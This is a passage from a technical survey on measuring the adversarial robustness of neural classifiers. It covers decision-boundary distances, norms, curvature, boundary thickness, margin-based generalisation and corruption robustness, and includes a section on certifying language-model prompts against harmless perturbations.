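The average distance can hide large differences between images. In *Feedback Learning for Improving the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Song, Wang and Li (2019) searched from CIFAR-10 images in up to 1,000 random directions and recorded how far each image had to move before its predicted label changed, with pixel values from 0 to 255. They then picked the image with the largest average distance in each class. For an ordinary network, these ten averages had a mean of 98.1 and a standard deviation of 85.7, and ranged from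 26.4 for the dog image to 252.5 for the bird.

Song and colleagues retrained the network on images from beyond its boundaries, with more examples for vulnerable classes. The mean margin of the same ten images rose to 146.7, and the standard deviation hardly changed, at 85.3. But the margin of the airplane image fell from 239.6 to 25.1. Someone who saw only the mean and standard deviation would conclude that retraining had helped all ten images.

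This is weak evidence about airplanes as a class. Song and colleagues chose the picture because its margin was unusually large in the original network, so its margin was likely to be smaller in any other network. The margin of another airplane picture, which they chose using the retrained network, rose from 26.6 to 150.7. Measuring along random directions also gives much longer distances than searching for the nearest boundary point does. To establish robustness bias, researchers need nearest-boundary estimates for many images per class.

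If errors count as zero distance, a class with more errors has a lower mean even when its correctly classified images lie just as far from the boundary as those of other classes. Reporting each class's accuracy separately from the distances of its correctly classified images separates the two effects. An attack that works better on some classes than on others could also create an apparent bias, so it is worth checking the result with lower bounds on the distance.

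### What to report

The robustness curve is the most useful single summary of the distances, because every other summary can be computed from it. Researchers comparing two networks should plot both curves on the same axes and state where the curves cross.

A few summary statistics make the curve easier to compare across papers. The median describes a typical input, and a few very large distances don't affect it. Low percentiles, such as the 5th and 10th, describe the fragile inputs that an attacker would reach first. If every measured distance is an upper bound on the true one, the mean, the median and every other percentile are upper bounds too, but the standard deviation may be too large or too small.

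Percentiles, like the mean, depend on how errors are counted. If a network misclassifies 6% of the images and each error counts as a distance of zero, its 5th percentile is zero no matter how far the other images lie from the boundary. In that case, it is better to report clean accuracy and then the distance percentiles for the correctly classified images.

Estimating low percentiles also requires a large sample. With 500 images, only about 25 have distances below the 5th percentile, and the estimate could easily fall anywhere between the true 3rd and 7th percentiles by chance. With 10,000 images, that range narrows to about 4.6 to 5.4.

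The mean and standard deviation are worth adding because they allow comparisons with earlier work. The standard deviation should be calculated across inputs, and the standard error and the variation between training runs should be listed separately. If the data contain classes or groups that matter to users, each needs its own curve, or at least its own median and low percentile.

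## What the nearest boundary point leaves out

Each image contributes one number to a robustness curve, its distance to the decision boundary. That distance depends on the choice of norm and describes only the nearest boundary point, so the rest of the boundary can look very different around two images at the same distance.

### Changing the norm or the units

Suppose two classifiers each take two input features. Model P uses only the first, with weights (1, 0), and has a logit gap of 0.3 at some input. Model Q uses both, with weights (1, 1), and has a gap of 0.5 there. The linear formula gives these distances:

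| Measure | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 distance | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| ℓ∞ distance | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| ℓ2 distance, second feature in a unit ten times larger | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Model Q looks more robust in ℓ2 and less robust in ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by the full amount, and only model Q's output depends on both.

In the last row, the second feature's values are a tenth as large, so model Q needs a weight of 10 on that feature to make the same decisions. Both classifiers still label every real object as before, but model Q's ℓ2 distance drops to a seventh of its former value.

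Images mostly avoid the units problem because all colour values share one scale. In *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020) divided each colour channel of CIFAR-10 by its standard deviation before measuring, which made distances about five times larger. The three standard deviations are almost equal, so this hardly affects comparisons between networks measured in the same way. A loan application that lists age in years and income in dollars has no common scale, so someone has to decide how many dollars count as much as one year before distances can be meaningful.

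The choice of norm matters more as the number of inputs grows. For a classifier with $n$ inputs, the ℓ2 distance is between 1 and $\sqrt{n}$ times the ℓ∞ distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3072 inputs, and $\sqrt{3072}$ is about 55, so two networks with the same ℓ2 distance at an image could have ℓ∞ distances that differ by a factor of up to 55.

Published networks rank differently under different norms. Scionis and colleagues compared 30 robust networks, 22 of which were adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations only. The CIFAR-10 network with the best ℓ∞ index ranked 16th of 20 in ℓ2. Robustness can also carry over between norms. At the usual ℓ2 limit, the ℓ∞-trained network of Wang and colleagues was more robust than the one that Maini and colleagues trained for three norms. These networks also differ in size and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training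 norm.

Scionis and colleagues warn that a network that resists dense perturbations, which change many pixels slightly, may be much weaker against sparse ones, which change a few pixels a lot. Other researchers have replaced the norms that measure the size of these perturbations. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues list alternatives based on human perception, on how much brightness must move between pixels and how far, and on paths that stay among realistic images.

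### Why random noise rarely finds the boundary

An attacker chooses the direction of a perturbation, but random noise has no preferred direction. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at ℓ2 distance $d$ from an image. If we add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every input value, only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across. That component also has standard deviation σ, so the probability of crossing is

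$$\Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Randomized smoothing uses the same relation in reverse to turn a probability into a distance.

For a CIFAR-10 image with $d = 0.3$ and σ = 0.1, the noise has a typical length of $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.5. That is 18 times the distance to the boundary, yet only about 0.13% of draws cross it. The component towards the boundary is typically about 0.1 and would have to reach 0.3, which is three standard deviations. For 10% of draws to cross, σ would have to be 0.23 and the typical length about 13. (These figures ignore the limits on pixel values.)

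Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that most practical networks need noise of very large variance before their predictions change, and that linear classifiers resist noise better as the number of inputs grows. With $n$ inputs, noise of total length $r$ has a standard deviation of about $r/\sqrt{n}$ in each direction, so less of it points towards the boundary as $n$ increases. A network can therefore keep the same prediction on nearly every draw of random noise even if every attack changes it.

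### What curvature changes

The curvature of a surface in a given direction is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best there. Count it as positive where the boundary wraps around the image and negative where it bends away. If the curvature in one direction along the boundary is κ, moving sideways by $t$ changes the remaining distance to the boundary by about $-\tfrac12 \kappa t^2$. Gaussian noise moves the image sideways in all $n-1$ such directions at once, and the average of $t^2$ in each is $\sigma^2$. With an average curvature of $\bar\kappa$, the probability of crossing becomes roughly

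$$\Phi\left(-\frac{d - \tfrac12 (n-1)\,\sigma^2\,\bar\kappa}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the CIFAR-10 example, an average curvature of 0.01 corresponds to a circle of radius 100, which would look flat in a plot of the region around the image. But it reduces the effective distance from 0.30 to 0.15 and raises the share of draws that cross the boundary from 0.13% to about 7%, even though the nearest boundary point is still 0.30 away. With the nearest point at the same distance, an average curvature of −0.01 lowers the share from 0.13% to about three in a million.

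This approximation assumes that the curvature is spread over many directions and stays constant out to the length of the noise. That length is 5.5, so curvature measured at a point 0.3 away may not hold that far out.

### Equal distance, unequal neighbourhoods

The share of the surrounding space that a network misclassifies can vary even more. In two dimensions, consider all the points within 0.5 of an input whose nearest boundary point is 0.3 away:

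| Misclassified region | Share of the neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| A disc of radius 0.05 | 1% |
| Everything beyond a straight line | 14% |
| Everything more than 0.3 from the input | 64% |

In 3,072 dimensions, the share beyond a flat boundary is around $10^{-300}$, while the share outside a ball of radius 0.3 is practically 100%, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface.

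An attacker who can search freely and move the input by 0.31 succeeds in all of these cases, so the distance is the right measure of robustness against that attacker. The share of points that are misclassified matters more for random faults, or for an attacker who has to guess.

### Fifty directions around each image

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for boundary points beyond the nearest one in real networks. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly. For each image they searched for the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label, then repeatedly searched for the shortest one at right angles to all the previous ones, until they had 50 directions.

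They plot the mean distances, and an appendix lists accuracy at several perturbation lengths. Dividing each accuracy by the network's clean accuracy gives the share of the 100 images that kept their label:

| Perturbation length | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 88% | 95% | 100% |
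| 0.25 | 2% | 11% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 72% | 96% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 81% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 19% |

The mean distance is the area under the robustness curve, so these figures also give bounds on the means. In the first direction, the ordinary network's mean is between 0.06 and 0.19, and the adversarially trained network's is at least 0.64. Adversarial training therefore increased the measured mean at least threefold.

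The boundary is also close along the tenth direction. On the ordinary network, a perturbation of length 0.25 in that direction changes the label of 89 images out of 100. A single flat boundary would not normally produce this result, because when the first direction points straight at a flat boundary, every direction perpendicular to the first runs parallel to the boundary and never crosses it.

Later directions could cross a flat boundary if the first search was poor, but its error would have to be large. If orthogonal directions meet a flat boundary at distances $d_1, d_2, \dots$ and the true distance is $d$, the sum of the $(d/d_i)^2$ cannot exceed 1. With a first crossing at 0.1 and nine more within 0.25, the true distance would be at most 0.064, so the first search's distance would be more than 50% too large. The boundary is more likely to be curved or to consist of several pieces facing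 different ways.

Directions that reach the boundary nearby are about as common around the adversarially trained network as around the ordinary one, once we allow for its longer distances. A perturbation of length 0.1 changes the ordinary network's label for 46 images along the first direction and 12 along the tenth. A perturbation of length 1 changes the adversarially trained network's label for 60 images along the first direction and 19 along the tenth. For these two networks, at least, the distance to the nearest boundary point gives a fair idea of how far away the boundary is along the next few directions.

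#### Measured curvature

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature on 50 of the images, in ten directions for each. They trained these networks with a smooth activation function because the boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Every boundary point had positive curvature in some directions and negative curvature in others. Near the images, the ordinary network's average curvature tended to be negative. If the average stays negative farther out, random noise should cross the boundary even less often than the formula for a flat boundary predicts.

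Adversarial training made the boundary flatter. Some of the flattening could follow from the longer distances, since enlarging the region around an image tenfold would multiply distances by ten and divide curvatures by ten. But the boundary was also flatter between pairs of unaltered test images, which suggests that its shape changed.

#### Training method and architecture

The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture did. With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 and a much larger WideResNet-70-16 had very similar distances. The adversarially trained WideResNet had longer distances than the adversarially trained ResNet, but their adversarial training settings also differed. The two architectures belong to the same family, so the result may not extend to very different ones. Paiton and colleagues trained only one CIFAR-10 network of each kind, although five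 training runs per method on MNIST gave similar results.

The nearest point also identifies only one wrong class. With adversarial training, the 50 directions led to a more even mix of wrong classes for eight of the ten original classes on the ResNet and six of the ten on the WideResNet. The mix matters when some mistakes are worse than others.

#### Limits of the greedy search

Each of the 50 distances is an upper bound. Each search depends on the directions already found, so a poor first direction affects all the later ones. Choosing the shortest perturbation each time also does not guarantee the largest possible set of close directions. The search objective includes cross-entropy, which makes it vulnerable to the saturation problem described earlier.

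Paiton and colleagues also sampled random directions between the 50 they had found and reported that distances rose smoothly and slowly as they included more directions. However, they dropped every sample whose boundary point lay outside the valid pixel range, which removed up to 60% of the samples for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. Distant boundary points were probably dropped more often, so the remaining distances may be too short on average.

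Fifty directions are also less than 2% of the 3,072 available, so they show little about what share of the whole neighbourhood is misclassified. Perturbations of similar length can also differ in how much they visibly change an image. With the adversarially trained network, a perturbation of length 1.12 made one ship look like a car at first glance, but a horse with a perturbation of length 1.2 was still clearly a horse.

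### Boundary thickness

Another approach is to measure how gradually the prediction changes on the way to the boundary. Yang and colleagues take a training image $x_r$ that the network assigns to class $i$ and an adversarial example $x_s$ that it assigns to class $j$. Along the straight line between them, they track $g_{ij}$, the probability of class $i$ minus that of class $j$. Boundary thickness is the average length of the part of this line where $g_{ij}$ lies between two chosen values α and β:

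$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\|x_r - x_s\| \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{\alpha < g_{ij}(x(t)) < \beta\}\, dt\right]$$

The point $x(t)$ moves along the line as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. The usual choice is α = 0 and β = 0.75, so thickness is the length of the part of the line where the network favours class $i$ by less than 75 percentage points.

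Boundary distance is the special case where $x_s$ is the nearest boundary point, α = 0 and β = 1. The condition then holds along the whole line, so the length equals the distance. Yang and colleagues call the smallest such distance in the dataset the "margin."

With any other β, thickness depends on the scale of the logits. For a linear two-class model, $g_{ij}$ reaches 0.75 when the logit gap is $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$, so the thickness is $1.95/\|w\|$ if the line is long enough. For model A from the earlier sections, that is 0.39. Dividing the temperature by 10 multiplies the logits by 10 and reduces the thickness to 0.039, but the input (1, 1) stays 0.4 from the boundary.

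#### Does thickness track robustness better?

Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training and varied one setting at a time: the learning rate, two penalties on large weights, the masking of image patches, or the length of training. For each network they computed the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images. Networks with thicker boundaries had smaller gaps and higher robust test accuracy. The average distance along the attack direction did not separate more robust networks from less robust ones, and the minimum distance was almost zero for all of them.

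The advantage of thickness disappeared abruptly as β approached 1, where thickness becomes distance, so thickness adds information about confidence. An overfitted network tends to be extremely confident on its training images, which makes its boundary thin, and the generalisation gap measures overfitting. Thickness is therefore a plausible warning sign of overfitting, but the comparison doesn't show that it measures the robustness of individual images better than distance does. The measured distances were also rough, because they came from a fixed-size attack that doesn't look for the nearest boundary point.

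The same doubt applies to the results for ordinary training. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, produced thicker boundaries than weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Training without weight decay produced the thinnest boundaries. Robustness to common image corruptions followed the same order. But mixup and weight decay can both limit the size of the logits, and thickness fell whenever the learning rate dropped during training, when networks often become more confident. Repeating the measurement after matching the networks' average confidence would help separate the two effects.

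### The average shift under noise

Random changes to the input can also move the logits in a consistent direction. Noise with a mean of zero leaves the average logit margin unchanged if the margin is a linear function of the input, but can shift it if the function is curved. A large starting margin may then be less safe than it looks.

In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) examine this shift when harmless changes to a prompt alter a model's answer. They test models on classification tasks in which the first word or word fragment the model generates determines the label. Some changes alter the prompt's layout, and others add typos, markup or lookalike characters.

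The method certifies a prompt if its margin exceeds the average reduction plus an allowance for random variation. Suppose the correct answer has a margin of 3, and the changes reduce it by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average remaining margin of 2 is four standard deviations, so by Chebyshev's inequality at most one change in 16 can reverse the answer. If the average reduction were 2.5, the remaining margin would be only one standard deviation and the inequality would guarantee nothing. Rescaling the logits doesn't affect the result.

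Zhou and colleagues also fitted a correction that predicts the shift from the model's internal features and subtracts it from the logits. The table shows the average share of prompts certified with Chebyshev's inequality at an accepted failure rate of 10%:

| Model | Layout changes: before | Layout changes: after | Text changes: before | Text changes: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9% | 17.4% | 20.7% | 29.5% |
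| Olmo-3-7B | 8.9% | 36.4% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 9.4% | 55.7% | 32.4% | 63.8% |

Accuracy on altered versions of the certified prompts was close to 100%, so the certificates were largely reliable. However, the correction for text changes lowered accuracy on unaltered prompts by an average of 16.4% for Llama and 12.8% for Olmo, but only 1.1% for Qwen. The tests used tasks on which prompt changes had already reduced accuracy, so the gains may be smaller on other tasks.

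These certificates cover random changes like the ones used to estimate the shift. They allow a small share of those changes to reverse the answer, and an attacker who can choose the wording would look for the ones that do.

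## Distance, accuracy and generalisation

For a correct prediction, a longer distance is an improvement until the region it protects includes inputs whose true class is different. Distance is measured on particular inputs, and whether it also indicates accuracy on new ones is a separate question.

### The ceiling set by the task

Suppose two inputs $x$ and $x'$ have different labels, lie a distance $R$ apart, and a classifier gets both right. Walk along the straight line from $x$ to $x'$, and let $b$ be the first point where the prediction stops being the label of $x$. Inputs with another prediction lie arbitrarily close to $b$, so $d(x) \le \|x-b\|$. Inputs just before $b$ still have the label of $x$, which is wrong for $x'$, so $d(x') \le \|b-x'\|$. Adding the two gives

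$$d(x) + d(x') \le \|x-b\| + \|b-x'\| = R$$

The two lengths add up to $R$ because $b$ lies on the line between the two inputs. The average of the two distances is therefore at most $R/2$, so one input can be farther than $R/2$ from the boundary only if the other is closer than $R/2$.

A classifier can reach this ceiling on a training set. If all differently labelled images lie at least $R$ apart, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image keeps each of them at least $R/2$ from the boundary. A point $z$ closer than $R/2$ to a training image $x$ is more than $R/2$ from any training image $x'$ of another class, because $\|z-x'\| \ge \|x-x'\| - \|x-z\|$, so $z$ gets the same label as $x$. This classifier may still do badly on new images.

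Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, measured $R$ as the smallest ℓ2 distance between two differently labelled training images. They also looked for a tighter limit, $R^*$. For each image, they found the closest weighted average of its nearest neighbours from another class. $R^*$ is the shortest such distance in the dataset. For example, an image at (0, 0) is 1.08 from each of its neighbours at (0.4, 1) and (0.4, −1), and half of that is 0.54. The neighbours' average, (0.4, 0), is only 0.4 away.

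| Dataset | $R$ | $R/2$ | $R^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.751 | 1.375 | 0.578 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.577 | 0.788 | 0.255 |
| FashionMNIST | 1.599 | 0.799 | 0.906 |
| MNIST | 2.398 | 1.199 | 1.654 |

$R^*$ is the tighter ceiling only for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. (It is also the smaller figure in the paper's second pair for SVHN, 1.003 and 0.525.) The usual ℓ2 test limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 is below both ceilings, so the spacing of the training images doesn't rule out perfect robust accuracy on those images at that limit.

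The ceiling $R/2$ follows from the labels of real images, whereas $R^*$ matters only if the blended image should not have the original's label. Kienitz and colleagues inspected blends from CIFAR-10 and found that most were strongly blurred, with no recognisable object, so a network trained to keep the original label on them learns from label noise. Only 132 of 450,000 blends lie within 1.375 of their original image, so $R^*$ describes rare cases.

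Their training experiment suggests the harm is real, though. They added 26,608 blends to the CIFAR-10 training set, each less than half as far from its original as the original's nearest neighbour of another class. Test accuracy fell when the blends had the original's label and rose when they had the neighbours' label. On SVHN, accuracy fell with either label.

### The boundary approaches during training

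In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues found that the boundary moves closer to the data during training, though one might expect the opposite. They trained convolutional and fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and used DeepFool to estimate ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances to the boundary after each pass through the data. The FashionMNIST graphs cover 1,000 training images, 1,000 test images and 40 passes.

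Before training, the images lay very close to the boundary. The average distance rose sharply during the first pass, then declined and never returned to its peak. It kept falling while test error also fell, and it was about the same for training and test images. The paper describes the same trend on CIFAR-10 but does not include those results, which are planned for a later version.

DeepFool gives only upper bounds on the distance to the boundary, so the estimates could show a similar decline if the search improved during training. Growing logits are unlikely to have caused the decline, because they would raise the estimates. The paper applies DeepFool to softmax probabilities, and when these saturate, the linearised steps become too long.

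Mickisch and colleagues doubted that overfitting or a lack of capacity explained the fall in average distance. Overfitting should raise test error, which was falling. A lack of capacity should affect any training method, but the average distance stayed high when they trained the same architectures adversarially, replacing half of each batch with images attacked by projected gradient descent. It declined only slightly on FashionMNIST and rose slightly on MNIST, where the ℓ2 average was nearly twice that of ordinary training. Test error on MNIST was close to zero with both training methods.

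Misclassified images lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and their distances shrank under both kinds of training. Cross-entropy penalises errors, so training moves the boundary towards these images and eventually past some of them, which then count as correctly classified images with very short distances. This explains part of the decline in the average distance, but Mickisch and colleagues also found that distances generally shrank among the correctly classified images.

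#### Closer in a few directions, farther in most

*Neural Expansion* (2026) helps explain how accuracy can improve while the distance to the decision boundary shrinks. It measures how far an image can move in a fixed direction before its predicted label changes, and ranks directions by how strongly the network's last hidden layer responds to a small step. In a fully connected MNIST network, the average distance rose from about 7 after one training pass to 11.5 after 50, in the paper's units, but it fell along the most sensitive directions. The nearest boundary point usually lies along a sensitive direction, so the distance to the boundary can shrink while most of the region around the image grows.

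The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 between these lengths and test accuracy over ten passes. That is weak evidence of a causal link, since any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate strongly.

Longer training does not always bring the boundary closer to the data. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) studies data that vary widely in some directions and very little in another. Training fits the boundary quickly in the wide directions and slowly in the narrow one. If the wide directions alone can't separate the classes, the boundary keeps becoming more robust late in training.

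### Short distances along useful features

If a network relies on a feature, a large enough change in that feature must change its prediction, so the decision boundary must cross the feature's direction. The data don't require a boundary across directions that carry no information about the class. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues tested this in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) by restricting DeepFool to chosen sets of directions.

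One experiment used artificial data in 100 dimensions, where the classes differed along one direction and the other 99 contained only noise. A ten-layer network classified every test point correctly. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction and 12.4 when the search for the boundary could use only the other 99.

For real images, nobody knows the informative directions in advance, so the images were split by spatial frequency. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies carry fine detail. On MNIST and ImageNet, distances to the decision boundary were short at low frequencies and long at high ones. On CIFAR-10, distances were more even across frequencies.

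This pattern could come from the network's design instead of the data. To test this, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the result. On MNIST and ImageNet, the pattern of distances largely swapped too, so most of it must come from the data.

A second intervention removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. The network trained on these images had very long distances to the decision boundary at those frequencies, and its accuracy on normal test images was 89.67%, compared with 93.0% for the ordinary network. The ordinary network classified only 27.45% of the filtered images correctly, because it had boundaries in the high-frequency directions and filtering moved most images across one.

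These results suggest that distances might fall as accuracy improves because a network that learns to use more features has more directions in which a small change affects its decision. Mickisch and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits what they observed.

They also show that adversarial training increased distances most at high frequencies, although the perturbations used in training were mostly low-frequency. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network did not use high-frequency features that the ordinary one had used, and its clean accuracy was 83%. Some of its extra distance came from not using features that help to tell the classes apart.

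### Predicting accuracy on new data

The hope that distance predicts generalisation comes from simpler classifiers. As *Margin in Abstract Spaces* (2026) recounts, support vector machines choose the linear boundary with the largest minimum distance from the training data. If that distance is large enough, their error on new data has a theoretical upper bound that doesn't depend on the number of input features.

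*Input Margins Can Predict Generalization Too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2024) tests the idea on deep networks. It uses the benchmark from the 2020 competition Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning, which has 550 trained networks in eight tasks. The networks in a task share a dataset but differ in design and training settings. All reach nearly zero training loss, so training accuracy can't distinguish them. The aim is to predict how they rank by test accuracy, using only the networks and their training data.

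Ordinary input distance predicted generalisation poorly. Mouton and colleagues offer an explanation based on earlier work by Stutz and colleagues. The border pixels of MNIST digits are always black, so a boundary point that an attack reaches by brightening them is little help in predicting how the network will label new digits. Mouton and colleagues therefore restrict the search to the directions along which the training images vary most.

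Principal component analysis finds these directions. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to those before it. If the rows of a matrix $P$ are the first $m$ components, the first-order estimate becomes

$$\tilde d(x) = \min_{j \neq i} \frac{z_i(x) - z_j(x)}{\|P\,(\nabla z_i(x) - \nabla z_j(x))\|_2}$$

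For model A at (1, 1), allowing only the first input to change raises the distance from 2/5 = 0.4 to 2/3 ≈ 0.67. Mouton and colleagues repeated the step as DeepFool does and kept every value within the range found in the data. They used only three to eight components per dataset and averaged the distance over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images.

The table gives Kendall's τ between mean distance and test accuracy:

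| Where the distance is measured | Average τ | Lowest task | Highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, main components only | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| First hidden layer | 0.51 | −0.07 | 0.80 |
| All hidden layers, averaged | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Input, any direction | 0.24 | −0.14 | 0.68 |

An average τ of 0.66 means that the distance ranks about 83% of pairs of networks correctly, compared with 62% for unrestricted input distance. Poor estimates of input distance probably don't explain the 62%, because the iterative DeepFool search was an even worse predictor of accuracy than the first-order estimate in the last row.

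The constrained distance was also competitive with methods that don't use margins. The competition's score measures how much information a method gives about the gap between training and test accuracy once the training settings are known. On the four held-out tasks, constrained distance scored an average of 27.26, against 24.18 for the best earlier method in the comparison and 22.92 for the winning entry.

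The method's performance depends heavily on the choice of directions. When Mouton and colleagues used later components on two of the tasks, τ gradually fell and eventually became negative. The method also has trouble comparing networks of different depths. In one task, the relationship between distance and accuracy differed between networks with two and six convolutional layers, so the same distance corresponded to different accuracies in the two groups. In the task where the method scored lowest, unrestricted input distance scored higher, at 0.36.

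A measure that predicts generalisation well does not necessarily improve it when used as a training target. Mouton and colleagues note that Elsayed and colleagues' margin penalty increased distances without a significant gain in test accuracy. They suggest constrained distance as an alternative target but didn't train any networks with it. *Position* (2025), which argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile, also says that the whole distribution of margins predicts generalisation better than the minimum margin does.

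### What gradient descent promises

The theory of large margins in deep networks concerns a different quantity from the one that attacks measure. Smorodinsky and colleagues summarise the main result, by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky, for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$. Suppose a two-layer ReLU network of this kind, with output $\Phi$ and labels $y_i = \pm 1$, classifies every training example correctly. Training in infinitely small steps then turns the weights $\theta$ towards a solution of the first-order conditions for

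$$\min_\theta \tfrac12 \|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,\Phi(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i$$

Solving this problem means finding the smallest weights that give every example an output margin of at least 1. For a linear classifier without a constant term, the size of the weights is also the slope of the output, so the smallest weights give the largest minimum distance from the examples to the decision boundary. In a deeper network, the size of the weights controls the slope only loosely. Meeting the first-order conditions also doesn't guarantee that the weights are the smallest that satisfy the margin requirement.

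An experiment by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues shows that a trained network's boundary can be much closer to the data than necessary. Either of two features could separate the classes. The classes sat at $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$ along the first feature and alternated every 10 units along the second, so a boundary that followed the alternation could stay 5 units from every point. The network learned the alternating pattern for $\epsilon$ below 0.2, but above 0.5 it switched abruptly to a straight boundary across the first feature. At $\epsilon = 1$, the points were therefore no more than about 1 unit from the boundary, although a distance of 5 was possible.

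The convergence result of Smorodinsky and colleagues covers a case in which training does approach the best boundary, but the shortfall shrinks only as $1/\ln t$. In their simulations, about a quarter of 10,000 runs with a standard random initialisation learned to classify both points. In a tenth of those successful runs, the shortfall settles towards at least 1 divided by a quantity that grows like $\ln t$, so reducing it to 0.01 would take more than $10^{40}$ steps at their step size.

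The setting is narrow, with only two hidden units and two training points. The result also concerns the *minimum* distance on the training data, so it neither explains nor contradicts the falling averages that Mickisch and colleagues observed. For linear classifiers, other researchers have proved that convergence is much faster when the steps grow as the loss shrinks. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that such steps could overshoot in a nonlinear network or permanently switch off its ReLUs.

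### Blur, weather and new sources of data

Small worst-case perturbations are rare outside laboratories, while blur, fog and unfamiliar cameras are common. Researchers disagree about whether robustness to worst-case perturbations predicts accuracy under these common changes. Most of them measure accuracy under attack at a fixed ε instead of distance to the decision boundary, so the evidence about distance is indirect.

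*Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) reports the most favourable result. It tests 6,466 adversarially trained architectures on CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. Robust accuracy had a fairly high rank correlation with accuracy under every severe corruption except changes in contrast.

Robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions can also change in opposite directions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 ImageNet networks. They measured robustness as a network's accuracy on attacked or corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean images. A larger training set made transformers, a common type of image network, more robust to corruptions but less robust to attacks.

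This is consistent with the correlation among the 6,466 architectures. Those networks were all trained adversarially and came from one family of designs. The comparison did not control for clean accuracy, so a better architecture could improve both scores at once. The correlation may not hold among public networks that differ in training method and amount of data.

Hesse and colleagues tested the effect of adversarial training itself by comparing adversarially trained networks with ordinary versions of the same designs. They found that adversarial training improved relative accuracy on new domains. It also made the networks rely more on shape and less on texture, which should help with sketches and silhouettes.

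*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) reports that adversarial training hurt accuracy under a different kind of shift. It tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks on ObjectNet, which shows objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles. Their accuracy dropped by more than their lower clean accuracy would explain. They showed no such extra loss on ImageNet-C, the ImageNet version of the corruption test. The paper's explanation is that adversarially trained networks depend more on spurious features, such as a background that usually accompanies an object, and ObjectNet breaks those associations.

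A single change to the training data can raise accuracy on some corruptions and lower it on others. When Kienitz and colleagues added their blends with the original labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise rose from 52.1% to 60.0%. Accuracy fell on five of the seven other corruptions they list, including defocus blur (from 69.1% to 64.7%) and fog (from 35.2% to 34.2%).

Clean accuracy is often a better guide than distance to the boundary to how a classifier will perform on new sources of data. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) finds that accuracy on several natural shifts rises linearly with ordinary test accuracy across many models, while ℓ∞ robustness doesn't follow this pattern. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) subtracts the accuracy under shift that a network's clean accuracy predicts. The remainder for natural shifts correlates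 only weakly with the remainder for artificial corruptions and attacks, with eight coefficients between −0.26 and 0.61.

*RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, found that networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also had higher robust accuracy on corrupted and re-collected versions of the dataset. This shows that resistance to attacks carries over to new images, but not that it predicts accuracy on those images without an attack.

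*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that more training data improves robustness to artistic renditions of objects much more than robustness to common corruptions, probably because large collections already contain drawings and paintings but few artificially damaged photographs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) points out that a feature can be extremely fragile under adversarial perturbations without being fragile under other changes, so researchers have to test robustness to each separately.

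Distance may be more useful for recognising unfamiliar inputs than for predicting accuracy on them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) uses the finding that familiar inputs tend to lie farther from the boundary than unfamiliar ones. A short distance can therefore suggest that an individual image is unfamiliar, although a familiar but ambiguous image may also lie close to the boundary.
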